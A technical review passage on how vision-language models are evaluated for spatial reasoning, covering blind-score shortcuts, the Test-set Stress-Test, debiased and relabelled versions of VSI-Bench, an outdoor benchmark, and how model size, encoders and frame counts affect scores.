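The cognitive-map experiment, in which models place the objects in a room on a 10-by-10 grid, tests the step between seeing and reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the distance right for 64% of the closest pairs of objects, 35% of pairs about four squares apart and none of the most distant pairs. Yang and colleagues infer that the model forms good local maps but no single map of the whole space.

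The scoring exaggerates that contrast because it allows an error of one square. The closest pairs are 1.0 to 2.1 squares apart, so a model that answered 1.5 for all of them would always be right. For pairs nine or ten squares apart, the answer must be within about 10% of the true distance. Scores would therefore fall somewhat with distance even if the model's errors were always the same percentage of the true distance. A fall all the way to zero is harder to explain this way.

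Maps also helped Gemini answer questions about relative distance. It scored 46% without a map, 56% after drawing its own, 66% with the true map and 78% with the true map on a finer 20 by 20 grid. There were only 50 questions, so each gain is five or six answers. If the scores are taken at face value, a correct and reasonably fine layout recovers 32 of the 54 points that Gemini was missing without a map.

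Some of the remaining 22 points are lost because the map lacks detail, not because of errors in reasoning. In a room six metres wide, each square of the finer grid is 30 centimetres across, but the distances in a question may differ by only 15 centimetres. The map also gives the centre of each object, while the questions are about distances between the objects' nearest points.

*DeSpatial* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave a model much more exact information. Its system uses Qwen3-VL-8B to select the relevant objects and call software tools that measure distances or work out directions. One run took object positions from networks that outline objects and estimate depth, while the other took them from the benchmark's own labels, which give a 3D box for each object. The model, instructions and measuring tools were the same in both runs.

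With the true boxes, the 8B model scored 98.2 on 4,030 questions from five tasks: object count, absolute distance, object size, relative distance and relative direction. On object size, the score was 49.7 with the estimated positions and 99.4 with the true ones. The team concludes that perception is a major bottleneck. Cleaning up the estimated outlines and depths, so that a patch of floor isn't counted as part of a chair, also raised the average from 57.6 to 68.8 on a sample of 504 questions from all eight tasks.

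The apparent conflict between this result and the 71% that Yang and colleagues attribute to reasoning comes mostly from how the two groups classify the same failure. A list of 3D boxes is an allocentric layout, so it gives a model both what it would have to perceive, such as which objects are there, and the result of combining many views into one map. Yang and colleagues count a failure to build that map as a reasoning failure, while Liu and colleagues count it as a perception failure. *RieMind* (2026) also gives models a scene description built from the true labels, and presents this as a way to measure reasoning on its own.

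The 98.2 score also overstates how well the 8B model reasons. Software did the geometry, and the boxes come from the same labels as the answers, so an answer based on a wrong label is still marked correct. The test also left out room size, routes and appearance order, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result shows that an 8B model is large enough to choose the right objects and calculation. For a robot that has to answer such questions, accurate geometry should help more than a larger language model, provided the robot has the computing power to run the extra networks.

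Sometimes a model only needs to know where to look. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL-4B on V-Star, a set of questions about small details in still images (not the video test V-STAR). The model gets 81.7% right on its own and 90.6% when the relevant region is marked and enlarged, so about half of its errors disappear. It still has to recognise the detail itself, so those errors came from failing to find it. Similarly, the small model in Plan-Bench could read the useful view but not pick it out from misleading ones.

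### What a larger encoder adds

The experiments so far change the language backbone, the reader or the information supplied. The limit could also be in the vision encoder, in which case enlarging the backbone would be the wrong remedy. Qiao and colleagues tried three encoders with the same 7B language model. SigLIP, with about 0.4 billion parameters, scored 43.5 on MMStar, while InternViT, with 6 billion, scored 42.7. The encoder that was fifteen times larger gave no benefit, though the two were also trained on different data.

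In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) varied size more systematically. They combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with vision encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion, and trained each encoder from scratch together with the language model. They compared the combinations by their loss on captions of pictures not used in training, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to each next word of the true caption.

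The loss fell by a steady amount each time the language model grew by the same factor. Larger encoders helped less and less. Tian and colleagues define the best encoder size as the smallest one that gains almost nothing from doubling:

$$E^* = \min \{\, E : L(E) - L(2E) < 0.01 \times L(75\text{M}) \,\}$$

Here L(E) is the loss with an encoder of size E. The best encoder size rises with the size of the language model, so a small language model can't take advantage of a large encoder. If the trend continues beyond 7B, the common practice of using one encoder across a whole model family is a mistake. The largest Qwen3-VL models, whose encoder is no bigger than the 8B model's, may then get too little visual detail. That could contribute to the levelling off of scores on BLINK, although no one has tested this.

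The gain from larger language models is limited evidence of better perception, because a better language model predicts caption text better whatever the picture shows. After "a dog catching a", it will give "frisbee" a high probability even without the picture. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring answers to questions about pictures, with language models from 340 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models do better on these questions too, but the gains are uneven, and reading text and charts depends most on model size. On the questions that test vision most directly, small models soon stop benefiting from more language training, while the largest ones keep improving.

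### Parameters reserved for vision

A model's total size also doesn't show what its parameters do. Some recent models have no vision encoder and feed image patches straight into the language model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an encoder's 0.4 billion parameters would be just as useful elsewhere. They trained many versions of a 1.7B model from scratch on the same data, with the same total computation for each version, including any separate training of the encoder.

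| Where the extra 0.4B parameters go | Visual questions | Text and charts only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vision encoder | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Nowhere (no encoder) | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Wider language model | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| Deeper language model | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| First eight layers, shared with text | 40.1 | 29.6 |
| First eight layers, for image tokens only | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Last eight layers, for image tokens only | 35.1 | 23.3 |

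Added parameters can replace the vision encoder if they sit in the first layers and process only image tokens, but not if they just make the language model bigger. A model with no parameters reserved for vision needs about three times as much training computation as one with them to reach the same score on visual questions. This holds for backbones from 0.6B to 6.4B. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ by five points or more in visual ability because of where those parameters are.

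The language models that Tian and colleagues tested contain separate weights for image tokens, which grow along with the rest of the model. Enlarging the language model therefore also enlarges a part that works only on vision, and some of the steady gain may come from that part.

Brown and colleagues found little benefit from training the encoder separately, as most developers do. More separate training raised the encoder's object-recognition accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model answered visual questions no better. All of this work used still images, and none of the backbones was a mixture of experts, so the findings may not carry over to video or to the largest models in families such as Qwen3-VL.

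### What the backbone does with the encoder's output

The language model could also fail to use information that the encoder has already extracted. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they took the features that the language model stores for each part of the picture and tested those features on their own in six tasks, including outlining objects, matching points between two pictures and following an object through a video.

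The table gives three of the results for LLaVA-OneVision 7B, whose encoder is a version of SigLIP adapted to the language model during training.

| Source of the features | Outlining objects of a named type | Matching points between pictures | Following an object in video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted encoder | 51.1 | 36.9 | 57.4 |
| Best features inside the language model | 54.6 | 46.1 | 65.8 |
| Original SigLIP | 59.1 | 41.6 | 59.8 |

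The adapted encoder does worse than the original on all six tests, so training it with the language model lost some visual detail. The language model improves on the adapted encoder's output in all six, but on three of them, all about outlining objects, it still does worse than the original encoder. The comparison favors the language model because the team picked its best features from many candidates.

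The improvement inside the language model is direct evidence that the backbone processes visual information. The improvement is largest on matching and tracking, which a moving robot needs to recognise the same chair from two places. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment that disabled part of the process by which an encoder relates each patch to the rest of the image. The language model largely made up for the loss. This would help explain why shrinking the backbone hurts perception even when the encoder stays the same.

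However, the information doesn't always reach the answer. The information needed to outline objects builds up through roughly the first half to two thirds of the layers and then drops steeply, perhaps because the later layers concentrate on producing text. In a third of BLINK's questions about artistic style, the features inside the model contained the right answer but the model gave a wrong one. Someone who saw only the answers would blame those errors on poor perception. Since all three models are about the same size, the study can't show whether a larger backbone would get more of this information into its answers. If it did, its perception score would rise even with no new information from the encoder.

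## Does a correct answer show that the model looked?

On BLINK's questions about artistic style, models sometimes had the right visual information and still answered wrongly. Models can also answer correctly without any visual information. If larger models are better at answering this way, scores will rise with model size even if perception doesn't improve.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a non-visual shortcut as any pattern, whatever its source, that makes the picture unnecessary for answering a question meant to test vision. The usual check is to rerun the test without the images or video, which gives the model's blind score.

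### General knowledge and regularities in the test

Some shortcuts come from general knowledge. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 centimetres tall. For these, a model that always answers 165 is off by at most 10% and scores at least 0.8 on VSI-Bench.

Other shortcuts come from regularities in the test itself. In VSI-Bench, the right answer to over half of the counting questions is 3 or fewer. Always answering 2 earns full marks when the true count is 2 and 0.4 when it is 3, which is probably how the most-common-answer baseline reaches 62.1 on that task. In the appearance-order task, 50 of the correct sequences include a clock, and the clock comes last in every one. A model can't get that pattern from general knowledge and has to learn it from questions like those in the test, so the blind score of a model that has never trained on such questions will mostly not reflect this kind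 of shortcut.

A model that never receives a video can score about as well as people on VSI-Bench's object-size task. Brown and colleagues trained one, a simple statistical model called a random forest, on the types of object in the questions and the correct answers. On questions held out from its training it scored 61.4, mostly by predicting the average size of each type of object. People who watched the videos scored 60.4 on their sample of questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.6, so Gemini's near-human score is no evidence that it measured anything. Predicting the average works because many types of object vary little in size. The benchmark's dishwashers, for example, average 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3. The average is little help for ceiling lights, whose mean is 72 centimetres with a standard deviation of 56.

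### How much a model can score blind

Models can answer many questions in several popular benchmarks correctly without seeing the images or video. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images or video, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual scores on average. Luck explains only part of this, since a model that normally gets 80% of four-option questions right would keep just 31% of its score by guessing at random.

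The same team fine-tuned a 3B language model on the text of the training questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without receiving any X-rays, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison on the held-out test, and beat radiologists by more than 10%. A model's rank on that benchmark clearly doesn't measure how well it sees.

A model's explanation of its answer doesn't show that it looked, either. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about pictures they had not supplied, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Models also scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the question assumed an image was there, so a blind test that asks for a guess may understate how well models can score without looking.

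Some tests do require looking. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* ran GPT-6 Astra three times on all 522 of its tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once. Many of the passes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

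A plain blind test shows what a model can answer without training on the benchmark's patterns. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how much there was to learn, so they trained a text-only model on the test set itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Split the benchmark's questions into equal parts, called folds, usually five.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the questions and correct answers in four of the folds, without any images or video.
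3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold.
4. Start again from the original language model and hold out a different fold, until every fold has had its turn.
5. Combine the results into one score for the whole benchmark.

The model never trains on a question it will be tested on, so it can't memorise the answers. Any improvement over the original language model has to come from patterns the questions share. The procedure takes about 20 minutes per benchmark on four data-centre chips.

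On VSI-Bench, a 7B language model rises from 24.7 to 42.7. LLaVA-Video-72B scored 40.9 with the videos, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the top score in the first tests, about 45. The 7B model's scores come from the October 2026 revision of the paper. The original version, from November 2025, reported a rise from 25.0 to 56.4, and the project's web page, *Test-Set Stress-Test (TsT)*, still shows those numbers.

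The revised stress test finds almost no gain on MMMU, the test of university subjects, but that doesn't make MMMU a better test of vision. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores 49.4 on it with the images and 42.8 without them. The main shortcut on MMMU is general knowledge, which a language model has before the stress test begins, so the model has little left to learn from the test. On VSI-Bench, general knowledge alone gives a low score, but learning the test's regularities raises it a lot. A benchmark therefore needs both the stress test and a comparison of scores with and without images.

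### A 20-point gain, with and without video

The stress test trains on the test set. Honest developers don't do that, but they do train on questions that software generated in the same way as the test questions, and these can contain the same regularities. To see what a model learns from such questions, Brown and colleagues followed VSI-Bench's procedure to generate 10,000 new ones about rooms from the training portions of the same datasets. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on these questions and tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the videos.

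| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |

The fine-tuned model scores higher without the video than the original model did with it. Its improved score with video therefore does not by itself show that it became much better at perceiving rooms.

The 1.6 points are probably closer to a minimum than to a good estimate of how much of the 20.4-point gain came from better use of the video. The blind score measures only what the model can do with text alone. Suppose fine-tuning taught the model both to measure a sofa in the video and to recall how long sofas usually are. Either skill could produce the right answer, so the blind gain would hide the visual one. Still, a 20-point gain on VSI-Bench is not by itself evidence of better perception, and this weakens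 the case that training matters more than size. The small models that score above 70 have mostly had far more fine-tuning of this kind. At least one of them also gets a lot from the video, since an early version of Cambrian-S scored 66.1 with it and 46.9 without.

### VSI-Bench-Debiased

One remedy is to delete the questions that a text-only model can answer. The stress test gives every question a bias score, which is the text-only model's confidence in the correct answer when that question was in the held-out fold. Brown and colleagues propose removing a small batch of the highest-scoring questions, rerunning the test, and repeating. They rerun the test because deleting some questions changes the patterns in the rest. For instance, if most of the counting questions with the answer "2" are removed, "3" may become the best guess.

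The released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, was a pilot for this idea. The team used hand-written filters for each type of question to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. In the table, the gap is the score with video minus the blind score.

| Model | Original: video, blind | Gap | Debiased: video, blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1, 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7, 32.0 | 16.7 |
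| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7, 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3, 20.3 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9, 27.0 | 9.0 | 29.6, 21.2 | 8.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 44.0, 31.6 | 12.4 | 37.5, 24.2 | 13.3 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3, 32.5 | 12.8 | 38.4, 25.1 | 13.3 |

The fine-tuned model's blind score had to fall, because the team deleted questions that models could answer from text alone. The wider gap between its scores with and without video is more informative, because deleting the same share of questions at random leaves that gap at 12.4 points. On the debiased set, fine-tuning adds 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without, a difference of 5.7 points, compared with 1.6 before debiasing. So the model did learn something visual, which the predictable questions had partly hidden. The other models in the table had no such fine-tuning, and their gaps hardly change, so the debiased set is most useful for judging models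 trained on spatial questions.

The filters also made the test smaller and changed its mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium relative-direction questions and 69% of the hard ones, but only 2% of the easy ones, which just ask for left or right. Easy questions now make up 55% of that task, up from 22%, and random guessing gets about 40% of it right instead of 34%. This weakens one of the best tests of whether a model can imagine a new viewpoint. Because the mix has changed, debiased scores are best compared only with other debiased scores.

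The choice of which questions to remove is also partly arbitrary. When software picked the questions, removing as many of each type as the hand-written filters had, the gap widened only to about 14.6. The language model and the random forest together marked 1,132 questions for deletion, but only 68 of these were marked by both. Brown and colleagues accept that there is no single correct set to remove.

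Another option is to keep every question and adjust the scores. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) finds that VSI-Bench scores depend strongly on the dataset a room came from, the type of object the question is about, the size of the correct answer, and simple visual properties of the video. Correcting for these factors substantially changes the ranking of models. A model's lead may therefore reflect the benchmark's mix of questions, even when it isn't due to chance.

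### Do blind scores rise with model size?

If larger models scored higher only because they know more, they should also score higher without visual input. Brown and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision on four benchmarks, with and without visual input. The table summarises their chart of the results.

| Benchmark | Blind score in larger models | Main source of the gains |
|---|---|---|
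| MMMU | Rises substantially | The larger language model |
| Video-MME | Rises | The language model and vision, about equally |
| CV-Bench (still images) | Rises | Vision, with some help from the language model |
| VSI-Bench | Almost flat | Vision |

A larger model's higher score on MMMU therefore shows very little about its vision. Knowledge may also explain much of why larger Qwen3-VL models improve far more on MMMU than on BLINK.

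VSI-Bench provides better support for the first view. LLaVA-OneVision's score rises from 28.0 at 0.5B to 40.2 at 72B, while its score without the video hardly changes, so the larger models must be getting more information from the videos. This answers the simplest objection, that larger models are just better at guessing. It also makes general knowledge a less likely explanation for their better estimates of object size, although the average score without video could stay flat if it rose on that task and fell on another.

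But a larger model could get more out of a video than a smaller one by reasoning better, even if both notice exactly the same objects. Subtracting the blind score removes only what a model can guess. It doesn't remove this reasoning advantage, because a blind model has no scene to reason about. *More Than Seeing* found, with text alone, that larger models do reason better about space.

Some knowledge is also useful only after a glimpse of the scene. A blind model asked for a room's floor area has no way to tell a bathroom from a factory. One frame shows which it is, and the model can then estimate the area from the typical size of such rooms. If a larger model has learned more about typical room sizes, it will score higher than the small model with video but not without it, even though it perceived no more of the scene.

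The pattern doesn't hold in every family either. In InternVL2.5, whose 8B and 26B models use language backbones from the same series, the increase in size added almost nothing that depended on the video. The larger model scores 1.3 points higher than the smaller one with video and 0.9 points higher blind. On the debiased questions, the gap between the video and blind scores is 13.3 points at both sizes.

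The LLaVA-OneVision result is therefore moderate evidence for the first view, but it comes from one fairly old model family. Comparing small and large models that have all had the same spatial training would be more useful, because regularities inflate scores most after such training. Nobody seems to have published blind scores for such a set of models. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the small models that catch up on VSI-Bench after training have caught up in perception or only in guessing.

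### An outdoor benchmark

Indoor distances are easy to guess because few things in a room are more than several metres apart. Outdoors, a bench might be 4 or 40 metres from a street lamp. *From Indoor to Open World* introduced a benchmark based on this idea in December 2025, first called OpenBench and later renamed OSI-Bench.

The researchers pushed a cart with two cameras, a laser scanner and motion sensors through campuses, parks, squares and shopping malls, then cut the recordings into clips of 15 to 30 seconds. The sensors supplied the true distances and speeds. The 8,736 questions cover nine tasks in three groups: relations between objects, static measurements and motion. One question asks for a pedestrian's average speed in metres per second, with no options to choose from. People score 60.3 on a sample of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 36.8.

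*From Indoor to Open World* compares two generations of two model families on this benchmark and on VSI-Bench. The table shows model sizes for which the paper reports both scores.

| Family | VSI-Bench, by size | Outdoor benchmark, same sizes |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 26.7 (2B), 33.5 (4B), 37.6 (8B), 37.3 (40B) | 17.1, 21.7, 24.5, 22.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 52.8 (2B), 56.6 (4B), 56.1 (8B), 61.4 (38B) | 21.7, 23.7, 28.5, 26.9 |
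| Qwen2.5-VL | 27.9 (3B), 36.8 (7B), 37.7 (32B) | 24.2, 27.1, 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.9 (2B), 58.4 (4B), 59.4 (8B), 61.5 (32B) | 18.4, 21.1, 31.2, 32.2 |

At similar sizes, the newer generation scores 18 to 31 points higher on VSI-Bench, which tests indoor scenes. Outdoors, the change ranges from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5. The team suspects that the newer models trained on indoor questions much like the benchmark's, and InternVL3.5's developers say they added spatial questions to its training data. What the newer models learned about indoor distances doesn't seem to help them outdoors. On outdoor distance questions, which are the same kind that VSI-Bench uses, InternVL3.5-38B scores 7.7 and the older InternVL2-40B scores 19.2.

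The benefit of size carries over better. From the smallest model in each row to the largest, scores rise by 8 to 11 points on VSI-Bench and by 5 to 14 outdoors. This gives the first view limited support. The team stresses that outdoor scores often level off or fall as models grow, and Qwen2.5-VL drops from 30.0 at 32B to 26.5 at 72B. Some of the rise in Qwen3-VL also comes from the 2B model's extremely low scores on measurements, such as 2.2 for an object's distance from the camera.

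Blind tests are less encouraging. Among the largest or latest models of six families, Gemini gained 12.4 points from having the video and the other five gained only 2.2 to 6.3, while people gained 22.6. The team concludes that models rely more on text than on visual input. But a small gain shows only that the video didn't help, not that the model ignored it, because a model that uses the video and misjudges it will gain nothing either. GPT scored 13.6 points lower with the video than without it when judging how far an object had moved, so the video evidently changed its answers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes that models also do better without images in some settings of another spatial test, SpatialEval.

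A further experiment suggests that the models fail to extract the geometry from the video. The team picked questions about the distance between two objects that never appear in the same frame. Given the video and the formula for the calculation, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 17.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.2. When the team also supplied the objects' positions and the camera's movement, both scored 98.8. With the positions and movement but not the formula, Qwen scored 59.2 and Gemini 85.4, so geometric reasoning is part of the problem too.

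### When typical sizes are wrong

A more direct test of whether a model looks is to show it something that contradicts its prior knowledge. In one example, *From Indoor to Open World* showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a miniature bedroom built at one third of normal size and asked for the length of the bed, which was 0.75 metres. Gemini answered 1.9 metres, citing common furniture dimensions. It gave the same answer when the picture included a real cat, whose size should have revealed how small the bed was.

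A single picture is weak evidence, so the team also ran a controlled test. They modelled 20 rooms on a computer and made a second version of each with oddly sized objects, such as a tiny bathtub or an oversized plant. The layout and camera positions stayed the same. Each version had 120 questions about sizes and distances.

| | Object size: normal, altered | Distance: normal, altered |
|---|---|---|
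| People | 62.5, 60.5 | 51.7, 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7, 29.7 | 37.3, 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.5, 28.3 | 43.0, 33.0 |

Both models lose about half of their score on object size, while people lose 2 points. The models had seemed nearly as good as people in the normal rooms, probably mostly because they knew how big furniture usually is. Their smaller losses on distance may have the same cause, if they judge distance from an object's assumed size.

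The models may still have measured the objects' sizes to some extent. If an object is half or double its usual size, answering with the usual size earns no credit, because the error is at least 50%. If the team had changed every object that much, a model that only gave typical sizes would score close to zero. The models scored near 30, so either many of the changes were smaller or the models partly adjusted for what they saw.

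Relying on typical sizes can be reasonable. A robot that assumes a bed is about two metres long will usually be right, and it can sensibly use an object of known size to judge others. But a child's chair or a half-height door isn't the typical size, so the robot needs the real measurement.

Rooms like these could also test the effect of model size more cleanly than blind scores do. When the objects change scale, larger models' scores should drop less than small models' if larger models see better, but as much or more if they only know more about furniture. The published results include only one open model, so they don't show which is true. Researchers can also remove the object that the question is about from the video and check whether the answer changes.

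## Are the answer keys right, and did the model see the evidence?

A model can answer correctly from the frames it was given and still be marked wrong, because the answer key is wrong or because none of those frames shows the object. *ReVSI* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, found both problems in VSI-Bench and rebuilt the benchmark to remove them. Both problems affect comparisons of model size, because better perception can't raise a model's score on these questions.

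### Wrong answers from faulty scans

The 3D reconstructions behind VSI-Bench's answers often have holes and distorted shapes, so an object clearly visible in the video can be missing from the labels, and the top of a door can be cut off. Zhang and colleagues manually checked every question about object counts, object sizes and room sizes. They found many wrong counts, some doors and windows with implausible heights, and questions with no clear answer, such as how many shoes are in a room.

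The project page, *Validity Pitfalls in VSI-Bench*, lists four questions about one scanned space. The last column gives the MRA score a model would get for the true answer.

| Question | Official answer | True answer | Score for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chairs? | 23 | 27 | 0.7 |
| How many tables? | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Longest side of the door? | 151 cm | over 195 cm | 0.5 at most |
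| Floor area? | 24.9 m² | 40.0 m² | 0 |

A perfect observer would average 0.3 at most on these questions. The team picked them as bad examples, so the typical loss is much smaller. A model trained on similar labels might do better than the perfect observer, for instance by learning that doors in these scans are often about 150 centimetres tall.

### Objects that never reach the model

The questions are written for the whole video, but evaluators often give the model only 16 to 64 frames. Zhang and colleagues worked out which objects appear in those frames and how many of the official answers are still correct. They assumed that every official answer is right for the full video, so their count leaves out any additional errors in the answer key itself.

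| Task | Still valid with 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Absolute distance | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Object size | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Relative distance | 54% | 80% | 92% |
| Relative direction | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Appearance order | 28% | 48% | 70% |
| All six tasks | 67% | 84% | 92% |

Missing objects affect relative distance more than most tasks because each question names five objects, and all of them have to be visible. One question about absolute distance involves a telephone that appears in the 32-frame version of the video but not in the 16-frame version, so a model given 16 frames can't measure the distance.

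The number of visible objects falls gradually as the model receives fewer frames. One room has 12 chairs, of which 11 appear in 64 frames, 9 in 32 frames and 6 in 16 frames. If the official answer stays 12, a model that correctly counts every visible chair scores 0.9 with 64 frames, 0.5 with 32 and 0 with 16.

Missing frames also affect some of the better evidence that size helps, the 18-point lead of LLaVA-Video's 72B model over the 7B one on appearance order. With the 32 frames the models received, only 48% of those questions had a valid answer. A perfect observer who guessed whenever an object was missing would have scored about 57, so the 72B model's score of 48.6 was much closer to the maximum than it appears. Its real lead over the 7B model may well be larger than 18 points.

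### What a perfect observer would score

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let v be the share of questions that have both a right key and visible evidence, and a the model's accuracy on them. Let u be the share with missing evidence, and g the score from guessing. A correct answer to any other question earns nothing, because the key is wrong, so

$$\text{score} = v\,a + u\,g$$

Guessing scores 25% on relative distance. As an illustration, we assume that 10% of the official answers are also wrong, and we compare a small model that gets 50% of the valid questions right with a large one that gets 70%. A perfect observer has a = 1.

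| Frames | Valid questions (v) | Perfect observer | Measured gap between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49% | 60 | 9.7 points |
| 32 | 72% | 77 | 14.3 points |
| 64 | 82% | 84 | 16.5 points |

With 16 frames, the measured gap is only about half of the real 20-point gap. A model family whose scores barely rise with size on such a test may therefore be improving more than its scores suggest.

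The formula assumes that both models do equally well on the faulty questions, but a larger model might be better at guessing what is in the part of the room it can't see, or might have learned more of the labels' errors. Either would add to its measured lead, so correcting a benchmark could make the effect of size look bigger or smaller.

### How the team rebuilt the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues relabelled 381 scenes from five datasets, checking the 3D boxes against the original videos. They corrected or completed existing boxes, added missing objects and drew room outlines by hand. The new labels cover 5,365 objects of 504 types, up from 3,185 objects of 65 types in VSI-Bench.

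They then wrote new questions, with separate versions for 16, 32 and 64 frames and for the full video. Each version includes only questions that can be answered from its frames, and the answers match those frames. The 16-frame version leaves out room size and route planning, which need a fuller view. They dropped appearance order from every version because it tests temporal memory more than 3D understanding, and it is often unclear when a half-visible object has "appeared".

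The new benchmark's questions are also harder to answer from general knowledge. It excludes object types that vary little in size, such as toilets, and keeps only 5% of the refrigerators between 170 and 200 centimetres tall. It leaves out distances under a metre, because objects that close together often appear in the same frame. Some questions ask for the farthest object instead of the closest, for the total number of two types of object, or for directions when facing away from an object instead of towards it.

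### Scores by size on the corrected test

The leading closed models score about the same on both benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro rises from 60.5 to 60.9 and GPT-5.2 from 49.2 to 50.9, but these scores cover only about a sixth of the questions, so rises of a point or two mean little. Open models lose up to 8.5 points overall, and some lose about 40% of their score on particular tasks. On object count, Qwen3-VL-8B falls from 70.0 to 40.4, which is below the 52.2 it would get by always giving the most common answer.

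The effect of size survives the correction. All scores in this table are for 64 frames and the same seven tasks.

| Family | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | Gain from size on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8B and 32B | 57.4, 61.8 | 49.1, 53.3 | 4.4, 4.2 |
| InternVL3.5, 8B and 38B | 55.4, 60.8 | 47.9, 54.1 | 5.4, 6.2 |
| LLaVA-Video, 7B and 72B | 36.3, 39.7 | 30.3, 37.8 | 3.4, 7.5 |

The benefit stays about the same in Qwen3-VL, grows slightly in InternVL3.5 and more than doubles in LLaVA-Video. But over half of LLaVA-Video's gain on ReVSI comes from absolute distance, where the score rises from 1.4 to 29.6. Always answering with the most common distance would score 40.1, so the 7B model probably has a more basic problem there than poor perception, such as answering on the wrong scale.

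Absolute distance and room size are the only tasks on which all three families gain more from size after the correction. From 8B to 32B, Qwen3-VL gains 6.5 points on absolute distance on VSI-Bench and 12.7 after the correction. On room size, it gains 7.5 points before and 10.7 after. Estimating room size requires a view of the whole space, and with the shortest distances removed, estimating absolute distance more often requires combining several frames. A larger backbone could plausibly help with both.

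The number of frames can matter more than size. On the five tasks that every version of ReVSI includes, Qwen3-VL-8B averages 43.7 with 16 frames, 47.6 with 32 and 51.7 with 64. The 32B model averages 46.2, 50.7 and 54.0. Four times as many frames therefore add 8 points, while four times as many parameters add 2 or 3. In InternVL3.5, size matters more: the 38B model with 16 frames does about as well as the 8B model with 64. (The questions differ slightly between versions, so these comparisons are approximate.)

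### Old and new kinds of question

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the open models' apparent strength on VSI-Bench to flaws in the old test. Their own breakdown suggests another cause: open models do badly on the new kinds of question.

| Model | Count one type | Count two types together | Closest object | Farthest object | Facing towards | Facing away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.3 | 61.9 | 73.0 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
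| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.9 | 18.0 | 67.2 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 62.4 | 31.4 | 68.2 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 62.5 | 24.2 | 54.7 | 35.3 | 45.8 | 27.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 67.6 | 19.9 | 66.6 | 48.2 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| Cambrian-S 7B | 61.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 | 6.7 | 77.0 | 20.0 |
| VLM-3R 7B | 58.4 | 24.8 | 67.3 | 25.6 | 84.3 | 14.6 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 30 points lower than on VSI-Bench, but only 7 points lower when counting one type of object. Most of the drop comes from questions about two types. It is hard to see why a model that can count chairs and count tables would perceive less when asked for the total.

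Cambrian-S finds the closest object 67% of the time but the farthest only 7% of the time, far below the 24% expected from guessing. It seems to name the closest object even when asked for the farthest. VLM-3R gets 84% of directions right when the question specifies facing towards an object and 15% when it specifies facing away, as if the model ignored the change in wording. Both models evidently recover a good deal of the room's layout. Their low averages on ReVSI show that they use it inflexibly, which would be a serious fault in a robot but is not a fault of perception.

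The same problem obscures how size affects relative direction in Qwen3-VL. The 32B model does slightly better than the 8B on questions about facing towards an object but worse on those about facing away. The facing-away questions account for the whole drop in the average, from 39.5 at 8B to 34.0 at 32B, which on its own looks like inverse scaling. The 32B model does no better than the 8B at counting one type of object, the task in the table closest to pure perception.

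### Gains from fine-tuning

Spatial fine-tuning helps less on ReVSI than on VSI-Bench. The table compares each fine-tuned model with the model it started from, averaged over the tasks that have scores on both benchmarks.

| Fine-tuned model | Gain on VSI-Bench | Gain on ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial-MLLM 4B, 820,000 samples | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| Visual Spatial Tuning 7B | 25.4 | 13.8 |
| VLM-3R 7B | 27.5 | 19.3 |
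| SpaceR 7B | 5.5 | −3.4 |

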